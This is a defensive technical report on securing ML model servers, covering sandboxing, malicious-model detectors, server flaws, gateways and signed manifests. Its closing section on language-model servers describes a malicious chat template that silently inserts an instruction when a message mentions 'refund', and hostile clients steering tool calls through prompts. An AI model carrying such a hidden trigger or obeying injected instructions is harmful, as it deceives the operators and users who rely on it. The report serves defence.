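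The rule makes sense for a framework whose developers already treat untrusted graphs as untrusted code, because someone who can supply the graph has easier ways to do harm than corrupting memory. But it means that TensorFlow's list of vulnerabilities can omit a known memory bug in a kernel, and that bug becomes important if an operator later accepts models from outsiders.

TensorFlow asks anyone who reports memory corruption in a model to demonstrate an exploit against a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company. If none of Alphabet's published models uses a certain operation, a researcher may struggle to get a bug in that operation recognized, even though a client could reach the bug in someone else's non-malicious model. When two operations do the same job, the more common one is probably safer.

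TensorFlow's developers generally save security fixes for a quarterly release, so an operator may run a vulnerable kernel for up to three months after the developers learn of the problem. A sandbox is the main protection during that time.

### Input formats that TensorFlow's developers consider safe

A request can also reach faulty code before any of the model's arithmetic begins, if the graph has to decode a file. Decoders are complicated, and many of them come from libraries outside TensorFlow. The security policy's list of safe formats covers more than images:

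| Kind of data | Formats |
|---|---|
| Images | PNG, BMP, GIF |
| Sound | WAV |
| Tables | CSV |
| Binary data | RAW, RAW_PADDED, PROTO |

PROTO stands for Protocol Buffers, the format TensorFlow also uses to store its graphs. Everything not in the table belongs in a sandbox, including JPEG images, all video and any format that needs the TensorFlow I/O add-on. In the policy's example, a malicious video file exploits a decoder bug and runs code on the server.

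The next bug may still be in a decoder for one of the listed formats, even if the decoder's library has a good security record. The developers treat a bug in a listed decoder as a vulnerability and try to fix it soon, but they leave operators to deal with bugs in unlisted decoders.

An operator who has to accept JPEG can put the decoder in a small, separate process, which converts the file to an array of pixels and passes the array to the model server. This process needs no access to the file system, the network or the model, so its sandbox can be much stricter than the server's. An attacker who takes over the decoder with a malicious image can return false pixels, but a client could have sent those anyway. The operator should start a new process for each image, or at least for each client, because a compromised decoder could otherwise keep copies of later clients' pictures.

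### Confinement layer by layer

Suppose an attacker uses a kernel bug in the server that runs the company's urgency classifier to run any code inside that process. If the server is unconfined, the attacker can read the company's files, replace its models and attack other machines on its network. Each layer of confinement removes some of these options.

The first layer of confinement is to run the model server under its own user account with few rights. Code inside the process has the permissions of the account that started it, so an attacker who runs code there controls the machine if that account is the system administrator's. With a dedicated account, the attacker cannot change the system or open other accounts' private files, but can still read anything that every account may read.

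A restricted view of the file system closes much of that gap. The operator gives the process only the folders it needs, such as the model directory and TensorFlow's libraries, and makes them read-only. Then neither a WriteFile operation nor an attacker's own code can put a new model into service. If the server must write a log, it can send messages to a separate logging program or write to one folder with a size limit. Elastic added a similar restriction for PyTorch models in its 9.4 series.

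Most model servers can also do without outgoing connections, because their replies travel back over connections that the clients opened. A firewall can therefore block every connection the server tries to start. This stops outgoing remote procedure calls, access to paths that begin with gs:// and attempts to contact the company's internal machines. If the models are in cloud storage, a separate program can download them to a local folder that the server can read but not change.

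A *system-call filter* works at a lower level, restricting the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as those to open a file, start another program or create a connection. On Linux, seccomp checks each of these system calls against a list and blocks those that the list does not permit. Elasticsearch's inference process uses seccomp together with Sandbox2, a sandboxing tool from Google. Once a model is in memory, serving it takes few kinds of calls, mainly to exchange data with clients, allocate memory and coordinate threads. The filter can therefore block calls that start other programs, which prevents an attacker from opening a command shell.

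A seccomp filter cannot replace the file restrictions because it cannot read the path in a request to open a file. It can check only the system call's number and numeric arguments, one of which is the address where the path is stored. The filter can therefore forbid opening files altogether, but it cannot allow the vocabulary file while blocking the private keys.

Quotas on memory and processor time limit an attacker's code as well as resource-intensive graphs. Someone who wants to use the server to mine cryptocurrency gets no more than the model's share of the machine.

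The last layer is a separate process for each tenant, meaning each customer whose models or data the operator has to keep apart. By default, ModelServer runs all its models in one process, so a memory bug in one tenant's model can expose the parameters and requests of every other tenant. The operating system keeps the memory of separate processes apart, but each tenant then needs its own copy of the framework, and batches are smaller.

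Separate processes also need separate accounts, because on many Linux systems a process can read the memory of another process running under the same account. Elastic's fixes in 9.4.5 and 9.5.1 include a setting that protects the program that manages its machine learning processes from this kind of access.

GPUs weaken the separation between processes. TensorFlow's policy warns that published research suggests one process may be able to infer another's data when they share a GPU, and that faults in GPUs might let an attacker leave malicious code running there. The operator may have to give the most sensitive customers GPUs that no one else uses.

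### A hole in a system-call filter

The software that confines a server can also be faulty. In ESA-2026-114, Elastic warned that an attacker's code could run with a "materially broader system-call surface than intended". The release notes for the fixed versions describe a gap in the system-call filter that probably explains the warning.

Linux identifies system calls by number, but a 64-bit program can also make calls using the older 32-bit convention, in which the numbers have different meanings. The number for getuid, a harmless request for the current account's identity, means socketcall in the 32-bit convention, and socketcall can open network connections. A filter that allows getuid by checking only the number would also allow socketcall. Elastic's filter now rejects every call that does not use the machine's own convention.

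The episode is a good reason to use several layers of confinement and to test each one. If a firewall had blocked outgoing connections, an attacker would have gained little from the gap. To test the layers, an operator can export a few small models that each attempt one forbidden action, such as reading a harmless decoy file outside the permitted folders, writing to the model directory or connecting to a test machine. Every attempt should fail. The test is worth repeating after every update to the server or the operating system.

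### Harms that no layer stops

The table matches the main harms with the layers that prevent or limit them:

| Harm | Layer |
|---|---|
| Reading the server's private files | Reduced account, restricted view of the file system |
| Replacing or altering a model on disk | Read-only files |
| Sending data to another machine | No outgoing connections |
| Starting another program | System-call filter |
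| Exhausting the whole machine | Memory and time quotas |
| Reading another tenant's memory | Separate processes |
| Wrong answers | None |
| Leaks between clients in a batch | None |
| Confidential data in a reply | None |

No confinement layer covers the last three, because they require nothing unusual from the operating system. A wrong score or a leak within a batch only changes numbers in the process's own memory, and confidential data can leave in a normal reply over a connection the server has to keep open.

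Even the strictest sandbox would let a graph read its vocabulary file and return the contents on request, because the model needs that file. No layer of confinement would stop the bug in ArrayFeatureExtractor from leaking data either, since the data is already in the process and leaves as the model's output. Confinement can only reduce how much data an attacker can steal, by keeping passwords, private keys and other tenants' data out of the process.

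### Comparing a model's system calls with the expected ones

Operators can also record what a model does and look for unusual behavior. Researchers have mostly studied this as a way to find malicious models before deployment, and the methods have improved since the first large attempt.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) traced 12,973 models as they loaded. The researchers searched the traces for a few suspicious system calls, such as those that open a connection or start a program, and reviewed the matches by hand. According to Ali and Case, 84% of the models the study flagged were false alarms. Frameworks make many of the same calls for legitimate reasons, so a deny list of system calls has much the same weakness as a deny list of operations.

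In June 2026, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* and listed what a model is expected to do. They reasoned that ordinary programs, such as text editors and web browsers, differ too much to share one list, but that models running in the same framework behave very much alike. For example, a PyTorch model that connects to a remote server while loading from a local file is suspicious whatever its purpose.

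Their tool, RE-MOAT, works in four steps:

1. It prepares the framework in advance, including the GPU, so that this activity does not appear in the trace.
2. It starts tracing immediately before the model loads or runs, and stops immediately afterwards.
3. It translates each system call into an action that takes account of the details. Reading the model's own file and reading a password file are different actions, although both use the same call.
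4. It compares each action with the list for that framework and phase, and logs anything that is not on it.

To write the lists, the researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. They checked by hand that an attacker could not abuse any of the resulting entries. The five lists cover loading and running models in PyTorch and Keras, and running them in TensorFlow. Each list has between 4 and 21 entries, and together they contain only 27 different entries.

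These lists are short because arithmetic makes no system calls. Unlike Elastic's allow list of operations, they do not have to grow when a model uses an unfamiliar calculation.

The researchers tested RE-MOAT on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from an earlier study. They reported no missed attacks and no false alarms, though they also call the false alarm rate "close-to-zero". If the public models were a random sample, zero false alarms would mean a true rate below about 1 in 26,000, with 95% confidence. The evidence on missed attacks is much weaker, because the same calculation for 31 attacks gives a miss rate of up to about 9%, and demonstration attacks are not a random sample of what a real attacker would try.

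Tracing added at most a few seconds per model, which is acceptable for a scanner. Digregorio and colleagues recommend a faster tracing method for continuous use on a busy server.

### Two other runtime detectors

Nambiar and colleagues published a different approach, DynaHug, in April 2026. As Ali and Case describe it, DynaHug loads PyTorch models in a sandbox and records which system calls they make and how often. It then trains a statistical classifier on harmless models of one type, such as text generators, and flags models that behave differently.

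Ali and Case tested DynaHug on 252 harmless and 84 malicious files, and it flagged all 336. They attribute this to the classifier, which had learned only from text generators and treated every other type of model as abnormal. The result is weak evidence of how well DynaHug works on text generators, but it suggests that an operator would need a separately trained classifier for each type of model.

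Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, which they presented in November 2026, had the opposite pattern of errors on the same files. It raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 malicious files:

| Why ModelShield missed the file | Files |
|---|---|
| The code ran but did nothing harmful | 23 |
| The code needed software missing from the test machine | 5 |
| The code worked only on Windows | 4 |
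| The code failed before doing anything | 4 |
| The file was mislabeled and contained no attack | 1 |

Most of the 23 files in the first row only printed a message, so these are forgivable misses for a malware scanner. An auditor would still want to know about the four that wrote files in harmless places, and would check whether clients could influence the path. ModelShield detected all five files in the second row once the missing software was installed, which shows how much a trace depends on the environment it runs in.

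Another reason ModelShield is less suited to public servers is that it flags a model that reads a sensitive file only if a harmful step follows, such as sending the contents over the network. A model on a public server can leak the contents in its reply without any such step. A list of expected actions, like RE-MOAT's, works better here because an unexpected read is enough to raise an alarm.

### Inputs that nobody tried

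A clean trace supports the claim that none of the requests tried during tracing caused an unexpected action. A graph audit aims to support the same claim for every request the server permits, by showing either that the graph has no operation that could cause such an action or that no permitted request can reach such an operation.

The difference matters most when harmful behavior depends on a condition. The urgency classifier's forgotten logging line ran only on long messages, and a deliberate condition can be much narrower. Suppose a graph writes a file only when the client sends one particular 32-bit number. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that number. An auditor who lists the operations in both branches would find the file operation without knowing the number.

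One advantage of a trace is that it records what the compiled code did, whereas an audit relies on the kernels and custom operations behaving as described. If a supposedly arithmetic operation opens a file, only the trace will reveal it. Neither method is likely to catch the bug in ArrayFeatureExtractor, because the audit relies on the kernel being correct and reading the process's own memory involves no system call.

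Monitoring a live server removes part of the limitation, because every real request becomes a test input. However, the monitor detects a problem only once the request arrives, which may be too late if it only keeps a log. A monitor that stops the process at the first unexpected action can prevent the harm, but each false alarm causes an outage.

An audited graph makes such a monitor easier to configure. The inventory of the re-exported urgency classifier lists no file or network operations that a request can reach, so once the model has loaded, the operator can set the alarm to go off at any attempt to open a file or start a connection, without guessing what is normal for models in general. TensorFlow may load some of its own libraries only when the first request needs them, so the operator should send a few ordinary requests, including a long message and a full batch, before switching the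 alarm on.

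## Putting an audited model before the public

The re-exported urgency classifier can pass a graph audit, but the company still can't connect it to the internet as it is. The audit doesn't cover how the server running the classifier handles connections or answers calls that never reach the graph.

### What a client can call

A model server usually offers four kinds of calls:

- Prediction calls run a graph on the client's input.
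- Information calls return a model's status or its metadata, such as the names and shapes of its inputs.
- Management calls load, replace or remove models.
- Monitoring calls return figures such as the number of requests or the memory in use.

Calls that only return information about a model can still help an attacker. According to TensorFlow, a status call to TensorFlow Serving's HTTP interface returns the status of every version if it doesn't specify one. A client could find a test version this way and then send requests to it. Honest clients rarely need these calls, because the company can publish the input format.

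Management calls are the most dangerous, because anyone who can load a model can replace the audited graph with another. TensorFlow's configuration guide describes a call that gives a running ModelServer a new list of models. The server unloads any model that is not on the list, so a single call could remove them all or replace one with a model from another directory. This call uses the same gRPC port as predictions, so opening that port to the public exposes both. The HTTP interface has no equivalent call.

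The table compares the defaults of three servers, based on TensorFlow's guides, NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* and the *Security Policy* of TorchServe, a server for PyTorch models.

| | TensorFlow Serving | Triton | TorchServe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | On through gRPC, and through HTTP if the operator sets a port | On through both | On, from the same machine only |
| Loading models while running | On | Off | Off |
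| Authentication | None | None | A token |
| Monitoring figures | Off | On | On, from the same machine only |
| Maintenance | Continues, with few new features | Continues, with a release most months | Ended |

TorchServe has the strictest defaults, but it is a poor choice for a new public service. Its developers plan no further security patches, according to its project page, and its owner archived the repository on 7 August 2025. The defaults are also easy to undo. The Docker image exposes all its ports to the host machine, and the project page's commands for starting a language model turn off the token check.

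A TorchServe archive can contain Python code as well as a model, and the server runs that code. An audit of the TorchScript graph inside the archive would therefore cover only part of the program. Kroll, a security consultancy that found two flaws in TorchServe in 2024, advises operators to approve these archives the same way they review code.

TensorFlow Serving is still maintained. The tracker Release Alert listed a release from 23 April 2026 as the latest, about a month after it came out. The notes in *github tensorflow/serving 2.20.0* list bug fixes but no major features.

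Triton, which NVIDIA now calls Dynamo-Triton, is developing faster but no longer suits every model in this report. NVIDIA deprecated Triton's TensorFlow component starting with release 25.03, according to *github triton-inference-server/server v2.56.0*. An operator with a SavedModel would have to either convert it to another format, which produces a new graph that needs a new audit, or stay on an old release and keep its security flaws.

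### Server flaws that no graph audit could find

*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published by the security company Wiz in August 2025, describes one such set of flaws. Triton lets a client on the same machine pass data through shared memory, which saves copying it. The server also uses shared memory internally, to communicate with the process that runs Python models. One of its error messages disclosed the name of this internal area, and Triton did not check that clients used only their own areas. An attacker without an account could therefore read and change the server's internal data, and potentially take control of the server.

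NVIDIA fixed the flaws in release 25.07. It later turned the client feature off by default, according to its *Triton Inference Server Release 26.04*. The flaws were in the code around the models, so even a server hosting only models as simple as the five-node graph could have been vulnerable. Some models that contain no Python were also exposed, because other parts of Triton rely on the Python component.

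MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) records a second case, a flaw that let attackers bypass authentication in every Triton version before 26.03. NVIDIA rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 because an attacker needed no account and might be able to run code. An operator who relied only on Triton's own access checks could have had no protection. The record, published on 20 May, also includes a US government assessment that found no exploitation.

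INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24264* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes another flaw, which could let highly compressed data make Triton unavailable, much as compressed strings can exhaust a graph's memory. If a server expands a compressed request before it runs the graph, a length check inside the graph comes too late. The limit has to be in front of the server and apply to the expanded size.

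Operators who updated Triton in the spring had to update it again after the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) warned in September of further flaws in versions up to 26.06.

### Servers left open to the internet

Many operators skip even the simplest protection. On 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 scanned for open servers running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that 4,209 of the 7,675 servers Rapid7 found (54.8%) showed signs of access by strangers.

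Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, so someone had changed this setting or forwarded the port on each exposed server. Its local interface requires no login and includes management calls, so anyone who can connect can load, copy and create models. Rapid7 checked the lists of installed models and found names that appear to be markers left by outsiders on 3,091 servers, and models loaded from a bare internet address on 1,817.

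The 54.8% could be too low, because strangers who only used the existing models would leave no trace in the list, or too high, because some of the models from bare addresses could belong to the servers' owners. Either way, an audit of the original models would be of little use on a server where strangers can add their own.

In a broader survey, researchers at Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI services, and only 2% required a login at the HTTP level, according to Paganini (2026) in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*.

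### Direct exposure or a gateway

TensorFlow's earlier policy allowed an audited ModelServer to be exposed directly to an untrusted network, though TensorFlow's developers still recommended authenticating requests. NVIDIA's current guidance for Triton is stricter. It describes deployments in which clients connect to a *gateway*, a separate program that checks each request before passing it on. Triton receives only "trusted, validated requests" and has no direct connection to the outside.

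The recent flaws are a reason to prefer NVIDIA's approach. A graph audit relies on the server to deliver requests correctly, and several of these flaws were in the code that delivers them. The packager Bitnami gives similar advice. Its *Connect to TensorFlow Serving from a different machine*, updated in June 2026, strongly recommends allowing access only from trusted networks.

A gateway works best with an allow list of calls. For most services, the list needs only one entry, the prediction call for one model. In the Triton case from August 2025, an attacker needed both an oversized request and a call to the shared-memory interface. A gateway that limited request size and forwarded only prediction calls would have blocked both steps.

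Blocking known management calls one by one is less reliable, because servers often have several routes to the same function. Triton can require a password for chosen groups of calls, but its optional routes for SageMaker, Amazon's hosting service, did not always enforce these restrictions. NVIDIA extended the restrictions to the SageMaker interface in release 26.04 and closed a gap in another SageMaker route three months later, in *Triton Inference Server Release 26.07*.

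These passwords are still useful as a second layer. NVIDIA's *Inference Protocols and APIs* shows how to set one for predictions and another for management. But all clients that use the same group of calls share one password, so the server can't use it to tell them apart, and NVIDIA marks the feature as beta.

NVIDIA tells operators to treat values in a request as untrusted, even from authenticated clients, and to check them before using them to open files, make network connections or decode media. It also recommends limiting input size, running time and the number of simultaneous requests.

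When a model returns several replies to one request, Triton can by default keep up to about 2.1 billion reply objects in memory for reuse, which is effectively no limit. NVIDIA advises operators who offer this kind of streaming to untrusted clients to set a lower number.

### How an audit goes out of date

A server that watches a directory can put an unaudited model into service within seconds. ModelServer watches its directory by default, as does Intel's OpenVINO Model Server, which checks for new versions every second and makes the highest-numbered one the default, according to OpenVINO's *Model Version Policy*. Triton doesn't watch its directory unless the operator enables this, but an NVIDIA walkthrough starts the server with a setting that makes it check every ten seconds, so an operator who copies that command turns off a safer default.

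Pinning a version helps, but a version number is only a folder name, so someone who can write to the folder can replace the files without changing the number. OpenVINO's server does not detect such a change while running, so the model in memory may differ from the files on disk. The server could then load the new files at its next restart, perhaps weeks later.

TensorFlow Serving can load versions 42 and 43 of a model together, with labels such as "stable" and "canary", so that operators can test the new version on a small share of requests. But a client can also request version 43 by number, so that version needs a full audit before the test unless the gateway chooses the version.

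An audit can also go out of date while the model's files stay the same:

| Change | What the auditor has to repeat |
|---|---|
| New graph, new signature or conversion to another format | Everything |
| New parameters | The checks that depended on their values |
| New vocabulary or other asset file | Its path, its size and its fit with the parameters |
| New framework version | The list of operations and their specifications |
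| New package or custom library | The operations and file systems it adds |
| Batching turned on, or larger batches | The memory bounds and the batch check |
| Higher limit on request size | The time and memory bounds |
| New kind of GPU | The kernels, the memory bounds and the batch check |
| Another model in the same process | The total memory and the separation of tenants |
| Another signature offered to clients | The inventory for that signature |

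If a server update does not change the framework, the graph audit remains valid, but the operator should repeat the sandbox and gateway tests. The inventory and these tests are worth automating so that a long audit does not delay security updates.

### Tying the verdict to a hash

To make sure that the server runs the model the auditor examined, the auditor can record each file's *cryptographic hash*, a short value calculated from the file's contents. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find two different files with the same hash.

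The 64-bit hashes in a SavedModel's own fingerprint file are too short for this purpose. A malicious supplier could prepare many variants of a harmless graph and a harmful one, and look for a pair with the same hash. For a hash of n bits, this takes roughly 2^(n/2) attempts:

- For 64 bits, that is 2³², or about 4.3 billion attempts, which take about 72 minutes at a million per second.
- For 256 bits, it is 2¹²⁸, which would take about 10²⁵ years at the same speed.

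The auditor would then approve the harmless graph, and the supplier could deliver the harmful one under the same hash.

The auditor puts the hashes in a *manifest*, a file that lists everything the verdict depends on. It should cover the graph, parameters, asset files, custom libraries and server program, along with the approved signature, batch size and request limits. Libraries matter as much as the model; NVIDIA warns that anyone who can add files to Triton's folders of server components may be able to run code on the server.

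The auditor adds a *digital signature* to the manifest, because an attacker who can replace the model may also be able to replace the list of hashes. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. (This is unrelated to a model's signatures, which are its entry points.) The secret key should be kept off the model server and the machine that trains the model.

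TensorFlow Serving's configuration guide describes no setting for checking such a manifest, so a small separate program, the loader, can do it:

1. The loader copies the new files to a folder that only it can write to.
2. It checks the auditor's digital signature on the manifest.
3. It calculates the hash of each copied file and compares it with the manifest. It rejects the model if a file is different, missing or not on the list.
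4. It makes sure that the manifest is not on a list of withdrawn models.
5. It moves the files to the folder that the model server reads, and the server has no permission to change them.

The copy comes first because otherwise someone could change a file after the loader checks it. The list of withdrawn models is necessary because an old manifest's digital signature stays valid, so an attacker could otherwise bring back a model that the company had removed for being unsafe.

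If a model's parameters change often and the auditor has shown that its graph is safe with any parameters, the auditor can sign the graph once and the training system can sign each checkpoint with its own key. The loader then checks both signatures and confirms that the new arrays have the same names, shapes and types as the old ones. An attacker who took over the training system could still make the model give wrong answers, but could not change which operations it runs.

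### The order of a release

The steps of a release depend on one another, so the order matters:

| Step | Who is responsible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Auditor | A list of every operation that a request can reach |
| 2. Verdict | Auditor, with the developer making changes | A graph with no unacceptable operation |
| 3. Bounds | Auditor calculates, operator enforces | Limits on request size, batch size and time |
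| 4. Batch check | Auditor | A decision on whether clients may share a batch |
| 5. Manifest | Auditor signs, operator installs the loader | A server that loads only approved files |
| 6. Confinement | Operator | A sandbox that has passed its tests |
| 7. Gateway | Operator | Authentication, rate limits and one permitted call |
| 8. Management | Operator | An interface that only administrators can reach |
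| 9. Logging | Operator | A record of who used which model |
| 10. Withdrawal | Operator, with the owner of the product | A tested way to remove the model |

The bounds come before the batch check because each proof of separation applies to fixed input sizes. The manifest comes after the four audit steps because it records their results. The operator tests the sandbox before opening the gateway, while clients still cannot reach the server.

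In a small company, one person may do most of this work, but it still helps if someone other than the developer signs the manifest, because developers easily overlook their own debugging code. A hosting service that accepts models from its users must either carry out the auditor's steps as well as the operator's, or treat every model as hostile and rely on confinement.

For the urgency classifier, the gateway could accept a list of up to 32 messages of up to 3,000 characters each. At four bytes per character, that is at most 384 KB of text. The gateway then writes its own request to ModelServer with a fixed model, version and signature, and copies only the messages from the client's request. The rate limit should count messages rather than requests, since a request with 32 messages takes up a whole batch.

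The management interface should be on a network that clients can't reach, with its own credentials. ModelServer's reload call shares a port with predictions, so the operator should open that port only to the gateway and administrators, and have the gateway use the HTTP interface. Kroll suggests an automated test that tries to reach the server from outside and raises an alarm if it succeeds, which would have warned the owners of the open Ollama servers.

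The log should record the client, the time, the manifest's hash, the number of messages, the running time and any error. It should not include the messages, because that would recreate the leak the auditor closed by removing PrintV2. The server should log the full error details but send the client only a short, general message, so that errors can't help an attacker as they could in the Triton case.

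A company may have to withdraw a model because of a new kernel bug, an alarm from the sandbox or an error in the audit. The plan can have four steps:

1. Block the prediction call at the gateway, which takes seconds and does not depend on the model server.
2. Put an earlier approved version into service, or continue without the model. The company could handle messages in order of arrival, for instance.
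3. Unload the faulty version and add its manifest to the list of withdrawn models.
4. Use the log to find out which clients the fault may have affected.

To roll back a faulty version, the operator should unload it as well as move the "stable" label back to the old version. Otherwise the faulty version stays in memory, and any client who can choose a version can still request it. The old version also needs an audit that is valid for the current server, because the framework or batch size may have changed since that version was last in use. The operator should rehearse the rollback before the first public release.

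### Language-model servers

On servers such as vLLM, the audit examines something other than a downloaded graph, because a downloaded language model often contains none. vLLM has its own code for each model family. The download consists mainly of the model's weights (its parameters) and a configuration file that names the family and gives the sizes of the arrays. An inventory of the weights file would list arrays but no operations.

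The server's code takes the place of the graph, so its version belongs in the manifest. The choice of model determines which part of that code a request can reach. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes a flaw that let attackers without an account exhaust a server's memory through one model family, Nemotron-VL. The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.10.2 until version 0.25.0 fixed it. Operators who served only other families were probably safe from it, just as a bug in one kernel does not affect graphs that never use that kernel.

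Several files that come with the weights can still act as programs:

| Part of the download | What it can do | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Custom model code | Anything Python can do in the server process | Keep it off, or review every file and run the server in a sandbox |
| Chat template | Add, remove or rearrange text in every prompt | Read it, and refuse templates from clients |
| Configuration file | Select the server's code and refer to custom code | Check it for such references |
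| Rules for splitting text into tokens | Take a long time on unusual text | Limit the length of the input and test extreme cases |
| Weights in Python's pickle format | Run code while loading | Use a format that stores only numbers |

Custom model code is the most powerful part of a model download. Some publishers include Python files for model designs that the server doesn't support yet, and the operator has to allow the server to run them. The server then runs downloaded code as well as loading weights, so the auditor has to pin the exact version of each file and repeat the review when it changes.

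A *chat template* is a short program that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads. It adds the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. It can also contain loops and conditions, so a malicious template could add a hidden instruction whenever a message contains the word "refund". The weights would be the same as in the original model, and tests that never mentioned refunds would show nothing unusual. A checkpoint value that selects a branch in a TensorFlow graph can have a similar effect.

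The server normally runs the template in a restricted mode that blocks access to files and the network, but the template can still change the prompt. Templates are usually short enough for an auditor to read in full. The manifest should include the template's hash, along with those of the configuration file and the token rules.

The advice about interfaces applies to these servers unchanged. On 9 November 2026, Chaudary tested vLLM 0.33.0 with an access key set (*Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, 2026). The usual route for chat requests rejected a request without the key, but the route for monitoring figures and a second route for predictions, /invocations, each accepted one. SageMaker uses the name /invocations for predictions, so the gap was in the same kind of alternative route that NVIDIA closed in Triton. An allow list in a separate gateway program blocked both open routes.

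Large models often run on several machines that exchange data over separate ports. These internal ports need the same isolation as TensorFlow's tf.train.Server. In its notes for Triton 26.07, NVIDIA tells operators to keep untrusted connections away from vLLM's host machines because of known flaws in an older interface and in Ray, which coordinates the machines.

The bounds on time and memory become limits on prompt length, reply length, and the number of images and simultaneous conversations. To keep clients' data separate, the auditor has to check saved conversations as well as batches.

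If an application lets the model call *tools*, such as a web search or a program that sends email, most side effects happen in those tools. The weights contain no list of the calls the model might make, and a hostile client can try to influence those calls through the prompt. The operator can instead audit each tool as if the client called it directly, and give the tool only the permissions that client should have.
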